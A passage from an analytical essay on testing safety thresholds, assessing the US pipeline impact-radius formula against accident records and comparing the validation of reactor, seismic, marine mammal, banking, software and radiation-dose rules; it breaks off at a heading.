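Stephens blamed wind-driven fire for the burning of distant houses at San Bruno. The rupture had damaged the water mains, and firefighters seem to have had no water for about an hour. His explanation is plausible because the formula predicts about 2,400 Btu at 600 feet, and by his equations wood cannot ignite below roughly 4,700 Btu. Houses that far away should have caught fire only from burning neighbours or debris. But this reasoning relies on the formula's heat estimate, which is the point in dispute. Lyons also gives longer distances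 than the NTSB's Danville report, with homes destroyed out to about 600 feet and damaged out to about 1,100 feet.

The NTSB report on Sissonville gives the wrong radius, 567 feet. Lyons and Stephens both give 436 feet, which matches the formula's result for the pipe that ruptured, which was 20 inches across with a maximum pressure of 1,000 psi. A 26-inch pipe at the same pressure would give 567, so the NTSB probably used the wrong diameter. The error weakened the NTSB's case, because damage at 610 feet is 40% beyond the correct radius but only 8% beyond the one in the report.

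Stephens replied that the Sissonville circle and the burned ground were comparable in area, and that directed jets had stretched the burn slightly along the pipe. According to ISHN's *NTSB releases initial findings in Sissonville pipeline rupture*, the fire damaged a strip almost 1,100 feet long along the pipe and about 820 feet wide. If the damaged area was roughly an ellipse, it covered about 16 acres, compared with nearly 14 for the circle. The areas are comparable, though the fire's was larger, but the fire reached 610 feet, compared with the circle's radius of 436 feet, which is more than a slight extension.

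For Danville, he said that the dead woman's home and every destroyed building lay inside the circle. Lyons puts destroyed homes as far out as about 675 feet, which is only some 40 feet outside it. The difference could depend on which part of a house each of them measured to.

The woman's death is weaker evidence against the radius than it appears. Her home stood about 310 feet south of the rupture, and the deputy found her about 640 feet south of the fire, so she seems to have fled outward from deep inside the circle. If she started running when the fire began and went in a straight line at Stephens's assumed 2.5 metres per second, his equations give a heat dose of about 4,200 before she reached 640 feet. He lists 3,500 as fatal to everyone. The formula would therefore predict her death, even though she died outside its circle. Her death does, however, contradict the assumption that people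 find shelter within 200 feet, since she covered about 330 feet without reaching any.

The burnt area at Danville is harder to reconcile with the formula. The NTSB reports that more than 30 acres burned, slightly more than the circle's area of about 29 acres. The formula had never failed on this measure in Stephens's original table. However, grass fires burned at Danville for almost two hours, and some of those acres may have been ignited by burning grass instead of the pipeline's heat.

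### Seventeen ruptures from 2017 to 2022

The NTSB's four accidents were examples of failure, so they cannot show how often the formula fails. A better source for that is a table by an adviser at the federal regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA). Nanney (2022), in *Regulatory Development & Current Implementation of Gas PIR*, listed 17 ruptures since 2017 with the calculated radius and the length and width of each "impact area". The length exceeded the radius in three:

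- Danville, Kentucky, at 704 feet against 634
- Uniontown, Alabama, at 468 feet against 431
- Clermont, Pennsylvania, at 500 feet against 486

Fire damage extended beyond the formula's radius in three ruptures out of 17 (18%). But Nanney gives a fire duration for only 11 of the 17, and ruptures that didn't ignite can't be used to test a formula about fire, so the relevant rate is 3 in 11 (27%). The formula doesn't account for debris, and two of the other six ruptures threw pipe beyond the radius. Pipe landed 430 feet away at Woodruff, Utah, where the radius was 419 feet, and 400 feet away at Lake Worth, Florida, where it was 366 feet.

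Nanney does not say whether "length" runs from the rupture to the farthest point or from one end of the burn to the other. If it is the end-to-end distance, a 704-foot burn centred on the rupture reaches only 352 feet from it. All three exceedances would then disappear unless the ruptures were well off centre.

The NTSB reported Danville's burnt acreage separately, which allows a rough check of that row. An ellipse would cover about 33 acres if 704 and 645 feet are distances from the rupture, and about 8 acres if they are end-to-end measurements. The NTSB's figure of more than 30 acres fits the first reading well and rules out the second for that row. Applying the first reading to Nanney's other ruptures is an inference, and different people may have supplied the figures for different rows.

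Other figures in the Danville row also differ from the NTSB's. Nanney has the ejected pipe landing 600 feet away and the gas shut off after 1 hour 52 minutes, while the NTSB gives 481 feet and 56 minutes. His list also omits a May 2020 rupture at Hillsboro, Kentucky, that Lyons includes.

If the lengths do run from the rupture, the formula looks moderately good. The three fires that went beyond the radius exceeded it by only 3% to 11%, and the median fire reached 79% of it. If we use width, which is close to Stephens's offset, instead of length, only the Danville fire exceeds the radius, by 11 feet.

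The formula ranked these pipes much less successfully. Across the 11 fires, the correlation between the calculated radius and the length burned is about -0.2. This is mostly due to two ruptures in Ohio, without which the correlation is about 0.6. At Batesville, the impact area was only 50 feet long, while the calculated radius was 629 feet. At Moundville, the figures were 250 and 943 feet. Both Ohio lines had a maximum pressure of 1,440 psi, which is higher than any in Stephens's table and typical of some new pipelines, such as the Rover line that Soraghan mentions. Two unusually small fires are a poor basis for judging the formula at those pressures.

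The comparison also depends on which pressure is used, because the legal radius is calculated from the maximum allowable pressure, while a fire depends on the pressure at the moment of rupture. In Indianapolis in 1997, a pipe with a legal radius of 417 feet was running at only about a third of its maximum pressure, which Lyons notes would have given a radius of 243 feet. Fire destroyed six homes and damaged 65. Lyons found only minor damage outside the legal radius, but the result was worse for the smaller one. Using the legal radius tests whether the rule protects people in practice, including the margin that operators create by running below the maximum, while using the actual pressure tests the formula itself. At actual pressures, Nanney's table still has three exceedances, but two more fires come within 2% of the radius: Dixon, Illinois, at 365 feet against 367, and Coolidge, Arizona,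 at 600 against 609.

### What accident records miss

Eleven fires in almost six years is a small sample. A count of 3 in 11 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 61% for the long-run rate. More generally, according to the National Academies' *Safety Review*, the most severe pipeline accidents can be too infrequent to show up as trends in incident reports.

Choosing accidents by their severity enlarges the sample but biases it. Lyons lists ten ruptures that the NTSB investigated and notes damage, injuries or deaths outside the formula's radius in seven. The NTSB presumably has more reason to investigate accidents that killed people or destroyed homes, so seven in ten probably overstates how often the formula fails for pipeline fires in general.

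Most ruptures also happen where few people live. Stephens warned in 2000 that the injury distances in his table mostly reflect where people happened to be standing. If a fire could have killed at 700 feet but the nearest person was 150 feet away, the record shows only a death at 150 feet. So the absence of deaths beyond the circle in past accidents is weak evidence that the circle is large enough.

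For this reason analysts compare the formula with burnt ground instead, but ground and people respond differently to heat. Stephens noted in 2022 that some materials ignite below 5,000 Btu and that fire can spread. Both effects extend burn marks beyond the zone of lethal heat and make the formula look less accurate than it is. He accepted that the formula had occasionally underestimated how far a fire burned, and gave fire spread as one reason.

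Burn marks can also understate the danger. Heat at the edge of the circle takes about 19 minutes to ignite a wooden wall but can kill a person much sooner. The Clermont fire lasted 22 minutes and would have weakened throughout. A fire like that could kill someone beside a wooden wall without igniting it, and bare or wet ground might show no mark.

Dead animals are in some ways better evidence of lethal heat than burnt grass. Lyons reports that animals were killed about 700 feet from the rupture at Coolidge, outside the formula's radius of 636 feet, although Nanney's table lists the fire as a success for the formula. The animal deaths are still ambiguous evidence, because Lyons attributes a human death at Coolidge to the initial blast, which may have killed the animals too.

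Better records would settle some of these questions. On PHMSA's accident form, operators report only whether damage occurred outside the radius, not how far away it was, as Congress's auditors found in GAO's *Gas Pipeline Safety*. The National Academies' *Review of Methods and Data Needs for Calculating the Potential Impact Radius*, which was in progress in 2026, is partly about the data needed to judge the formula.

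Stephens's notes on the 1994 Edison fire record a time as well as a distance, which helps in testing the formula. The gas ignited one to two minutes after the pipe broke, and apartments 500 feet away and beyond caught fire seven to ten minutes after the break. At 500 feet the formula predicts about 12,000 Btu, enough to ignite wood within half a minute by Stephens's equations. The nearest apartments took at least five minutes to catch fire after the gas ignited, which suggests that the actual heat there was well below the prediction.

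Yet the same fire caused burn damage as far as 960 feet away, where the formula predicts about 3,250 Btu, too little to ignite wood. Fire spreading between buildings could explain the farthest damage, but not how the apartments first caught fire, because the NTSB found that heat radiating from the gas fire had ignited several roofs. The roofs may have needed less heat to ignite than the wood in Stephens's equations, or the flame may have leaned towards them. Without a heat reading from that night, there is no way to tell.

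## Controlled tests, simulation and back-testing in other safety rules

Engineers can measure the heat from a pipeline fire by deliberately rupturing a pipe surrounded by instruments. Few hazards can be tested this directly. Regulators of reactors, buildings, fishing and banks have instead tested their formulas on small parts of the problem, on simulated cases, or on data from days when nothing went badly wrong.

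### Rupturing pipelines on purpose

Sanai (2000) describes two full-scale experiments by an international group of gas companies. They ruptured a 76-kilometre length of 36-inch pipe at 60 bar (870 psi), lit the gas immediately, and measured the escaping flow, the shape of the fire and the heat around it. The gas industry used tests on this scale to validate PIPESAFE, software that models how the flow and the fire change over time, whereas the PIR formula assumes a steady fire.

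Rothwell and Stephens (2006), in *Risk Analysis of Sweet Natural Gas Pipelines*, compared a version of the models behind the PIR with PIPESAFE. Within certain limits, the simple models gave reasonable and generally slightly cautious estimates of the risk to people. Stephens later reported that the predicted numbers of deaths were very similar for 12-, 24- and 48-inch pipes. This is good evidence that a steady fire is an acceptable simplification, but weaker evidence for the legal radius, because the study compared risks and deaths instead of distances, and the tests behind PIPESAFE included no pipes larger than 36 inches.

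Cowling, Phylaktou and colleagues (2019), in *Thermal Radiation Hazards from Gas Pipeline Rupture Fireballs*, report two ruptures of a buried 48-inch pipe at 134 bar (about 1,940 psi). In the first test, an instrument 200 metres downwind recorded a peak of just over 70 kilowatts per square metre after six seconds, and one at the same distance upwind recorded 35. Stephens's equations give a steady 77 for this pipe and distance, so they did not understate the heat there. But the test doesn't resolve the NTSB's complaint about the first seconds of a fire, because only about 90 tonnes of gas fed the fireball. Stephens's steady fire would burn that much in eight seconds, and a long pipeline would have kept supplying more.

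The test did expose a bad constant in another formula. The international oil and gas producers' association had adopted an equation that gave 61% as the share of the fire's energy released as radiation. The calculated heat near the fire was about 60% too high with that figure, but the predictions fitted much better with 30%, a common assumption for large hydrocarbon fires.

The two tests also show that burnt ground is unreliable evidence. The pipe, pressure and gas were the same in both. In March, after rain and snow, the fire did little damage to the grass. In June, grass caught fire 150 to 250 metres away.

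### Britain's MISHAP model

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, uses a model called MISHAP to draw planning zones around pipelines. MISHAP combines fire calculations with the chance that a pipe will fail. According to *The history of land use planning* (2019), written for UKOPA, the association of British pipeline operators, the outermost zone ends where a person's yearly chance of receiving a dangerous dose of heat falls to 0.3 in a million. A dangerous dose is one that would kill about 1% of the people exposed.

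In 2008 the operators complained that MISHAP's initial gas flow was two to ten times higher than PIPESAFE's. UKOPA's *Release Rate Comparisons* (2025) reproduces the follow-up, in which the engineer who had made the complaint compared the models on four typical pipes, found a factor of 1.8 to 2.5, and withdrew the claim of ten. (UKOPA's 2019 history still gives the range as two to ten.) MISHAP's fireballs contained 1.56 to 2.03 times as much gas as PIPESAFE's, but this lengthened the hazard distances by only 16% to 33%.

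One of the four cases revealed a fault in the method that could have been found without a real fire. The method lowers the heat from the fireball's surface from 270 to 200 kilowatts per square metre once the fireball holds more than 125 tonnes of gas. As a result, it calculates a 50% chance of death at 292 metres from a 188-tonne fireball, but at 295 metres from a smaller, 112-tonne fireball.

HSE kept its model at the time. It had already checked the model against accidents. Its *Report on a study of international pipeline accidents* (2000) found that the model generally overstated the consequences of fireballs and always understated those of the longer-lasting jet fires. HSE's *Report on a second study of pipeline accidents*, which drew on more than a hundred accident reports, confirmed the finding about fireballs.

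HSE's *Revised fireball and jet fire models for pipelines* (2026) proposes replacements. HSE tested the jet fire models against about 200 heat readings from published experiments. One model overstated the heat in 114 readings and understated it in 75, although accident reviews had faulted it for understating jet fires. According to HSE, the reviewers had compared the model's predictions for a jet fire alone with ground burned by both a fireball and a jet fire. The model HSE had been using for natural gas did worse, overstating the heat in 158 of 172 readings, so HSE proposes to drop it.

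HSE had much less evidence for its fireball model. It adapted an industry model whose developers had tested it against large-scale experiments, but HSE never received the data from the largest tests. Instead, HSE compared its version with the industry model's output for seven invented pipelines. The fireball radii from the two models agreed to within 11%. This is verification in the sense used earlier, because it shows that HSE reproduced the industry model well but not how well either model matches a real fire.

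Instrument readings were available for one small rupture, of a 150-millimetre pipe, and they fitted the new model poorly at close range:

| Distance (metres) | Measured heat (kW/m²) | New model (kW/m²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 55 | 24 |
| 75 | 30 | 19 |
| 110 | 15 | 14 |
| 150 | 8 | 10 |
| 184 | 5 | 8 |

HSE had to estimate several inputs and drew no conclusion from the mismatch. The proposed models would shorten the outer zone by an average of 28.5% across 584 British gas pipelines. The old fireball model was probably too cautious, since it gave distances to a dangerous dose more than twice as long as the industry model's. But a regulator that shortens a safety distance should be able to see the experiments that justify the change.

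### The temperature limit for reactor fuel

Nuclear fuel sits inside thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding. If a cooling pipe breaks, the tubes heat up, react with steam and turn brittle. They may shatter when emergency water reaches them, and broken fuel is hard to cool. US rules therefore require operators to show by calculation that the cladding would stay below 2,200°F and that no more than 17% of its thickness would oxidise.

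Operators originally calculated the oxidation with the Baker-Just equation:

w² = 33.3 × 10⁶ × t × e^(−45,500/RT)

Here w is the zirconium consumed in milligrams per square centimetre, t is the time in seconds, T is the temperature in kelvin and R is the gas constant, 1.987. A tube wall 0.625 millimetres thick, oxidising from both sides at 2,200°F, reaches 17% in just over three minutes. At 2,300°F, the limit that applied before 1973, it does so in less than two minutes.

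Hache and Chung (2001), in *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria*, reconstruct how the Atomic Energy Commission set the new limits after a long public hearing. The main evidence came from Hobson, who oxidised tubes in steam, dropped them into water, cut them into rings and crushed the rings. At 275°F, roughly the temperature of the water refilling a reactor, slowly crushed rings could still bend somewhat if the brittle layers took up no more than 44% of the original wall. The Commission's staff then showed that a limit of 17% oxidation, calculated with Baker-Just, was stricter than the 44% limit on brittle layers.

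Other experimenters had heated and quenched tubes, and their results suggested that 2,200°F was cautious. The Commissioners found this reassuring but did not rely on it, because nobody could list all the forces on a fuel rod in a damaged core. They preferred to require that the metal still be able to bend, which would help it withstand forces they had not foreseen.

Later experiments supported the oxidation and temperature limits. In the early 1980s, Japanese researchers clamped tubes at both ends before quenching them. The large safety margin seen in free tubes mostly disappeared, but the 17% oxidation limit still held. In a French reactor test, a rod broke up at only about 16% oxidation, but it had reached roughly 2,430°F, above the temperature limit. The oxidation limit was therefore safe only together with the temperature limit.

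These experiments tested the limit itself. To predict whether a reactor would reach it, engineers use computer models of the whole accident. The US government built the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT) to test those models. It was a working 50-megawatt reactor in Idaho in which operators could imitate a broken cooling pipe. *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments* (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989) describes a series in which each experiment came closer to the worst conditions that licensing assumes. Cladding temperatures stayed well below the limit throughout.

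The models had not predicted an important effect seen in the first experiments, where water rushing through the core cooled the fuel within seconds of the break, before the emergency system started. Researchers worried that the temperature sensors welded to the cladding were acting as cooling fins. Tests elsewhere showed that the early cooling was real, although the sensors did lower the peak temperature somewhat. For experiment L2-5, the operators cut the pumps' momentum to prevent this cooling. The cladding temperature then peaked at 1,479°F, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and emergency water cooled the core within 65 seconds.

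*Analysis of LOFT loss-of-coolant experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* concluded that early cooling was also likely in a large commercial reactor, which meant that existing safety calculations were more cautious than engineers had believed. In 1988 the NRC began to accept realistic calculations with stated uncertainties alongside the deliberately pessimistic ones, but it did not change the 2,200°F limit.

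The weakness was in the 17% oxidation limit, which operators had been applying outside its tested range. Hobson had used fresh tubes, but cladding absorbs hydrogen during years of service, and hydrogen makes it brittle at lower levels of oxidation. NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria*, a rule proposed in 2014, would account for hydrogen.

Test conditions can also remain in use after the reasons for them no longer apply. Armstrong, Pacheco Duarte and colleagues (2026) found in *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution* that laboratories testing heavily used fuel still heat it by 5°C per second, a rate that comes from early embrittlement studies and does not represent a real accident.

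### Earthquake factors and simulated collapse

US building codes require a building to resist a sideways force of roughly

V = S × W / R

where W is the building's weight, S is the strength of the design earthquake's shaking as a fraction of gravity, and R is a factor for the type of structure. If S is 1, a 10,000-tonne building that behaved perfectly elastically would have to resist a force equal to its whole weight. A concrete frame with the most careful detailing has an R of 8, so its designer provides for only 1,250 tonnes. The code relies on the frame to bend and absorb energy without falling.

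Committees of engineers originally set these factors largely by judgement, comparing new systems with the few whose behaviour in earthquakes they knew. By the early 2000s the US provisions covered more than 75 systems, many of which had never been through a severe earthquake. The Federal Emergency Management Agency then published *Quantification of Building Seismic Performance Factors* (FEMA P-695, 2009), which tests a proposed R by simulating collapse.

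The engineer designs a set of sample buildings using the proposed R and models each one on a computer, including how its parts crack and weaken. The computer shakes each model with 44 recorded ground motions and scales them up until half of them bring the building down. The collapse margin is this level of shaking divided by the level in the "maximum considered earthquake", the most severe that the code takes into account. After a correction for the kind of shaking that rare earthquakes produce, the chance of collapse in that earthquake is

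P = Φ(−ln(margin) / β)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and β measures total uncertainty. The proposed R passes if P averages no more than 10% across a group of similar buildings and exceeds 20% for none of them.

Part of β comes from differences between earthquakes. The rest depends on ratings, from superior to poor, of the design rules, the laboratory tests and the computer model. To limit its chance of collapse to 10%, a building needs a margin of 1.90 when β is 0.5 and 2.45 when β is 0.7. An inventor with weak test data must therefore either design stronger buildings or run more tests. The PIR formula has no such adjustment for uncertainty, so its radius would be the same if every constant were twice as uncertain.

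While the method's developers were still trying it out, their simulations showed that tall concrete frames designed to the 2005 edition of the national design standard were too likely to collapse. That edition had dropped an earlier minimum force for tall buildings. A supplement restored the minimum in 2007, before an earthquake had tested any of these frames.

The simulations also predicted high collapse rates for short, stiff buildings, but few such buildings had collapsed in real earthquakes. FEMA's *Short-Period Building Collapse Performance* (2020) found that more realistic models of the walls removed much of this discrepancy for wood-framed buildings. Without the record from real earthquakes, engineers might have tightened the rules for houses because of an error in the simulations.

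### A limit on marine mammal deaths

Fishing gear accidentally kills whales, dolphins and seals. Under amendments to US law in 1994, the government calculates for each population the number of deaths from human causes that it can sustain, called the potential biological removal:

limit = N_min × ½R_max × F

N_min is a deliberately low estimate of the population. R_max is the population's maximum possible yearly growth rate, by default 4% for whales and dolphins and 12% for seals. F is a recovery factor between 0.1 and 1.

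Suppose a survey estimates 10,000 dolphins with a standard error of 50%. N_min is then about 6,700, and with F at 0.5 the limit is 67 deaths a year. If a better survey cut the error to 20%, the limit would rise to 85. As with FEMA's β, poor data make the rule stricter, so the fishing industry has a reason to want better surveys.

Regulators could not reliably test a limit by setting it and watching the population, because surveys can miss even large declines. Taylor and colleagues (2007), in *Lessons from monitoring trends in abundance of marine mammals*, calculated that surveys would miss a halving over 15 years in 72% of large whale populations. Wade (1998), in *Calculating limits to the allowable human-caused mortality of cetaceans and pinnipeds*, instead used simulated populations whose true size he knew. Each run calculated a limit using only error-prone survey estimates, then removed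 that many animals from the population.

Wade required at least 95% of the simulated populations to meet each of two standards. A population that began at its most productive size had to be at or above that size after 20 years. One that began at 30% of carrying capacity (the number its habitat can support) had to recover to its most productive size within 100 years. With unbiased but imprecise surveys, both standards were met if N_min was the 20th percentile of the estimate, which has an 80% chance of being below the true population size.

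He then biased the data. In some trials the surveys counted twice as many animals as existed, and in others observers missed half the deaths. Setting F to 0.5 was enough to meet both standards in these trials.

The reason follows from the basic model, in which a population of N animals with carrying capacity K grows by R_max × N × (1 − N/K) a year. If managers know N exactly and F is 1, deaths balance growth when the population is at half of K, where it grows fastest. With F at 0.5, the balance point rises to three-quarters of K, and a twofold error in one input brings it back to half. The recovery factor can offset only one large error at a time. If surveys double the count and observers also miss half the deaths, the dolphins in the example would settle at about a third of K, even with the cautious N_min.

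The US fisheries service adopted both the 20th percentile and the default of 0.5. Punt and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise under harder conditions, such as sudden die-offs, in *Robustness of potential biological removal to monitoring, environmental, and management uncertainties*. They found that bias in the population estimates was among the most important factors, and that some of the published settings might need adjusting. Nobody can check the 100-year standard against real animals until the 2090s.

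### Counting banks' bad days

Banks forecast their trading losses with value at risk, which at the 99% level is the loss a bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, let banks calculate their required capital from their own models, generally as three times the average forecast. A bank could then save money by understating its risk, so the Committee also required a back-test. The bank counts its "exceptions", the days in the past 250 on which its loss exceeded the forecast.

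A correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average, but luck will vary the count. If each day is independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250−k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days from 250. For zero to four exceptions, the chances are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. They add up to 89.2%, so a correct model has a 10.8% chance of five or more.

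The table adds the same calculation for a faulty model whose losses exceed the forecast on 2% of days.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Capital multiplier (1996) | Correct model | Faulty model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | 0.02% | 3.0% |

A year of data does not separate these two models well, because the faulty one incurs no penalty 44% of the time. With four years of data (1,000 days) and a cut-off of 15 exceptions, a correct model would fail about 8% of the time and the faulty one would pass only about 10% of the time. But a four-year test would be slow to detect that a model had stopped working.

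The Committee dealt with this by matching the penalty to the strength of the evidence. In the yellow zone the multiplier rises gradually, and a bank can argue that it was unlucky. In the red zone, which a correct model reaches about once in 4,000 years, supervisors presume that the model is wrong. Because the Committee published the table in advance, nobody could decide what counted as failure after seeing the results.

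The calculation assumes that one bad day does not make another more likely, but in a crisis it does. During 2008, many large banks had far more than ten exceptions. Their models had fitted calm markets, and a year of good results was weak evidence of how they would perform in a panic. The Committee later added capital requirements based on periods of stress and replaced value at risk as the main measure, but kept counting exceptions as a check.

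The capital is meant to keep a bank solvent through losses far larger than its worst day in a hundred. The most important number, the multiplier of three, was supposed to cover those losses. Back-testing counts only ordinary bad days, so even a perfect score would not show whether three is enough.

### Testing without a governing relationship

An experiment measures the physical process itself, but usually on part of the system or at a reduced scale. Hobson crushed rings of cladding, and LOFT had a small fraction of a commercial reactor's power. Engineers could apply the results to full-size reactors because they understood how heat, water and metal behave at both scales. The results did not apply where that understanding was incomplete, as with hydrogen in old cladding.

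Simulation can cover situations that nobody could stage, such as a century of whale deaths. However, it tests a threshold only against errors that someone thought to include, and a mistake in the model can look like a fault in the threshold, as happened with short buildings.

Of the three methods, back-testing needs the most data, though it relies least on theory. The pipeline regulator's list contained 11 fires in almost six years. At that rate, it would take about 135 years to collect the 250 outcomes that a bank produces in one year.

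The pipeline, reactor and earthquake cases rest on established physics, combined with constants fitted to tests. The marine mammal and banking rules had no complete theory to rest on, because Wade's growth equation only roughly describes how populations behave and nobody has a stable law of market losses. Simulations showed that the removal limit worked across the errors Wade specified. The Basel test worked on ordinary trading days but gave little warning of the crisis.

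Both rules also adjust to new data. A new survey changes the number of deaths allowed, and each trading day adds to the count of exceptions, so an error in the original formula need not last. This is possible because regulators can repeatedly measure the number of animals left or the money lost, both of which are close to the harm itself. Regulators could not correct a rule in the same way if it had neither a governing relationship nor such a measurement.

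## When the harm is too rare or too small to observe

Regulators can't count some harms the way banks count trading losses or fisheries scientists count whales. A disaster may be so rare that no test programme would last long enough to include one. Or the harm may be a common disease such as cancer, so no one can distinguish the few cases that a low dose of radiation adds from the millions that would have occurred anyway.

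### What a clean record can show

Suppose every trial has the same unknown chance p of failure, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

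p ≈ 3/n

When a series of tests produces no failures, the rule of three estimates the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate as three divided by the number of tests. An engineer who runs 300 tests without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but not that it is below 0.1%. The rule slightly overestimates this limit in small samples. If none of the 11 pipeline fires in the federal list had gone beyond the calculated radius, the upper limit on the long-run share of fires that do would have been 24%, compared with the rule's estimate of 27%.

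The trials also have to be countable and resemble real use. The lack of any AI catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety partly because nobody knows how many trials it represents.

### One failure per billion flight hours

The US aviation target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a design meets this target takes three billion hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years for a single aircraft flying continuously. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would need about 820 years, and the design would have to stay the same throughout.

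Engineers avoid this problem for mechanical parts by using a formula. If each of two pumps fails about once in 100,000 hours, which a laboratory can measure, and they fail independently, the chance of both failing in the same hour is one in 10 billion. Duplicating software doesn't give the same protection, because both copies contain the same mistakes. Separate teams can write separate programs, but Knight and Leveson (1986) ran a million tests on 27 programs written independently to one specification and found that they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

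In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that there is no practical way to measure software reliability at the level aviation requires. Testing the finished program takes too long. Extrapolating from how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs doesn't help much, because the last bugs almost never cause failures. Anyone who multiplies the failure rates of two programs must first show that the programs fail independently.

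Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the target allows them to fail together no more than once in a billion hours. Then no more than one in 10,000 of the first program's failures may coincide with a failure of the second. By the rule of three, demonstrating that takes 30,000 failures of the first program without a coincidence. At one failure per 100,000 hours, collecting them takes three billion hours, which is as long as testing the pair directly, so the multiplication saves no testing time.

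Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered an assessor who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for t hours without failing. For that assessor, the chance that it will run for another s hours is

t / (t + s)

So after 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 10,000 is even, and the chance of a billion is about one in 100,000. An assessor who expects a billion failure-free hours after such a test must have more or less expected them beforehand. The test would probably not have exposed a bad program either, since one that is 100 times worse than the target would pass 10,000 hours 99.9% of the time.

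That prior belief could come from careful development, from the record of similar systems or from mathematical proof. Littlewood and Strigini found that none of these could justify a number near one in a billion. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software was working as specified when it pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from one sensor.

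Aviation regulators have in effect accepted the argument. DO-178, the industry standard for flight software, sets out how developers should write and check their code and doesn't require them to demonstrate a failure rate. The billion-hour figure remains the target for the aircraft, but nobody measures the software against it.

### Eight billion mice

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called such questions "trans-scientific" in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), meaning that people can ask them of science but science cannot answer them. One of his examples was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Measuring it directly would require building perhaps 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years.

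Weinberg's best-known example concerned the small effects of low radiation doses. Experiments had shown that about 30 roentgens of X-rays doubled the mutation rate in mice. Standard-setters then considered a yearly dose close to 150 millirems acceptable for the public. If the effect is proportional to dose, 150 millirems should raise the mutation rate by 0.5%. Weinberg reported that confirming that increase at the 95% confidence level would take about 8 billion mice. At a 60% confidence level, which few scientists would accept, it would still take 195 million.

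The numbers are so large because random error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many animals or people. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers (those other than blood cancers), and a common estimate is that each sievert of radiation adds 5 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer. The table shows how many people an ideal experiment would need in each of two groups, one exposed and one not, to have an 80% chance of detecting the added risk at each dose. Doses are in millisieverts (mSv), and 10 mSv equals 1 rem, the older US unit.

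| Extra dose (mSv) | Extra cancer deaths per 1,000 people | People needed in each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 5 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 10 million |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 billion |

The legal limit for a member of the US public is 1 mSv a year from any licensed operation. An experiment to test this limit would have to follow two groups of people until death and make sure they did not differ at all in smoking, diet or medical care.

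### The linear no-threshold model

Regulators set radiation limits with the linear no-threshold (LNT) model:

R(D) = R₀ + αD

R₀ is a person's risk of cancer without the extra radiation, D is the dose, and α is the added risk per unit of dose. The model has no threshold because the added risk is zero only when the dose is zero. At 5% per sievert, a worker who received the US limit of 50 mSv every year for 40 years would accumulate 2 sieverts and have an added risk of about 10%.

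Most of the evidence for α comes from the Life Span Study of atomic bomb survivors from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Ozasa and colleagues (2012) analysed deaths among about 86,600 survivors with estimated doses and found that a threshold of zero fitted the data best. But the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most countries follow, considers the proportional pattern clear only down to about 100 mSv. Below that, natural variation in cancer rates and small biases increasingly hide any effect.

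The survivors also received their dose almost at once, while workers receive theirs over decades, which gives cells time to repair damage. Scientists allow for this by dividing the slope by a correction factor. The ICRP uses 2, and the US National Academies used 1.5 in 2006. In its July 2026 proposal to revise the radiation rules, the NRC calls the choice of factor a matter of scientific judgement. So scientists calibrate the model's slope at high doses and then adjust it by an uncertain factor before anyone applies it to the doses that the rules govern.

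### Nuclear workers

Studies of nuclear workers come closest to a direct test, because employers have recorded the workers' doses for decades. The largest study, INWORKS, combines records from France, the UK and the US. The NRC's *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021), a decision that rejected three petitions against the model, reports that INWORKS covered more than 308,000 workers in 2015 and found strong evidence that low doses spread over time increase deaths from leukaemia.

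Richardson and colleagues (2023) updated the results for solid cancers in the *BMJ*. Among 309,932 workers, 28,089 had died of solid cancer, and the rate of these deaths rose by an estimated 52% per gray (for this kind of radiation, about one sievert), with a 90% confidence interval of 27% to 77%. When they included only doses below 100 mSv, the estimated increase was 112% per gray (45% to 180%). Below 20 mSv, the interval included zero.

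This is substantial evidence against a threshold as high as 100 mSv, though the effect is small. The average worker had accumulated roughly 20 mSv, which implies an increase of about 1% in deaths from solid cancer. The difference could be that large if workers with higher doses smoked slightly more, and the study had no smoking records for most workers. Excluding lung cancer changed the result only modestly, so smoking is a less likely explanation but still a possible one.

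A separate analysis of nearly 120,000 US workers found that cancers unrelated to smoking rose by 0.7% for every 10 mSv. This is close to the INWORKS slope, but INWORKS includes the same workers, so the two results aren't independent.

### The critics' case

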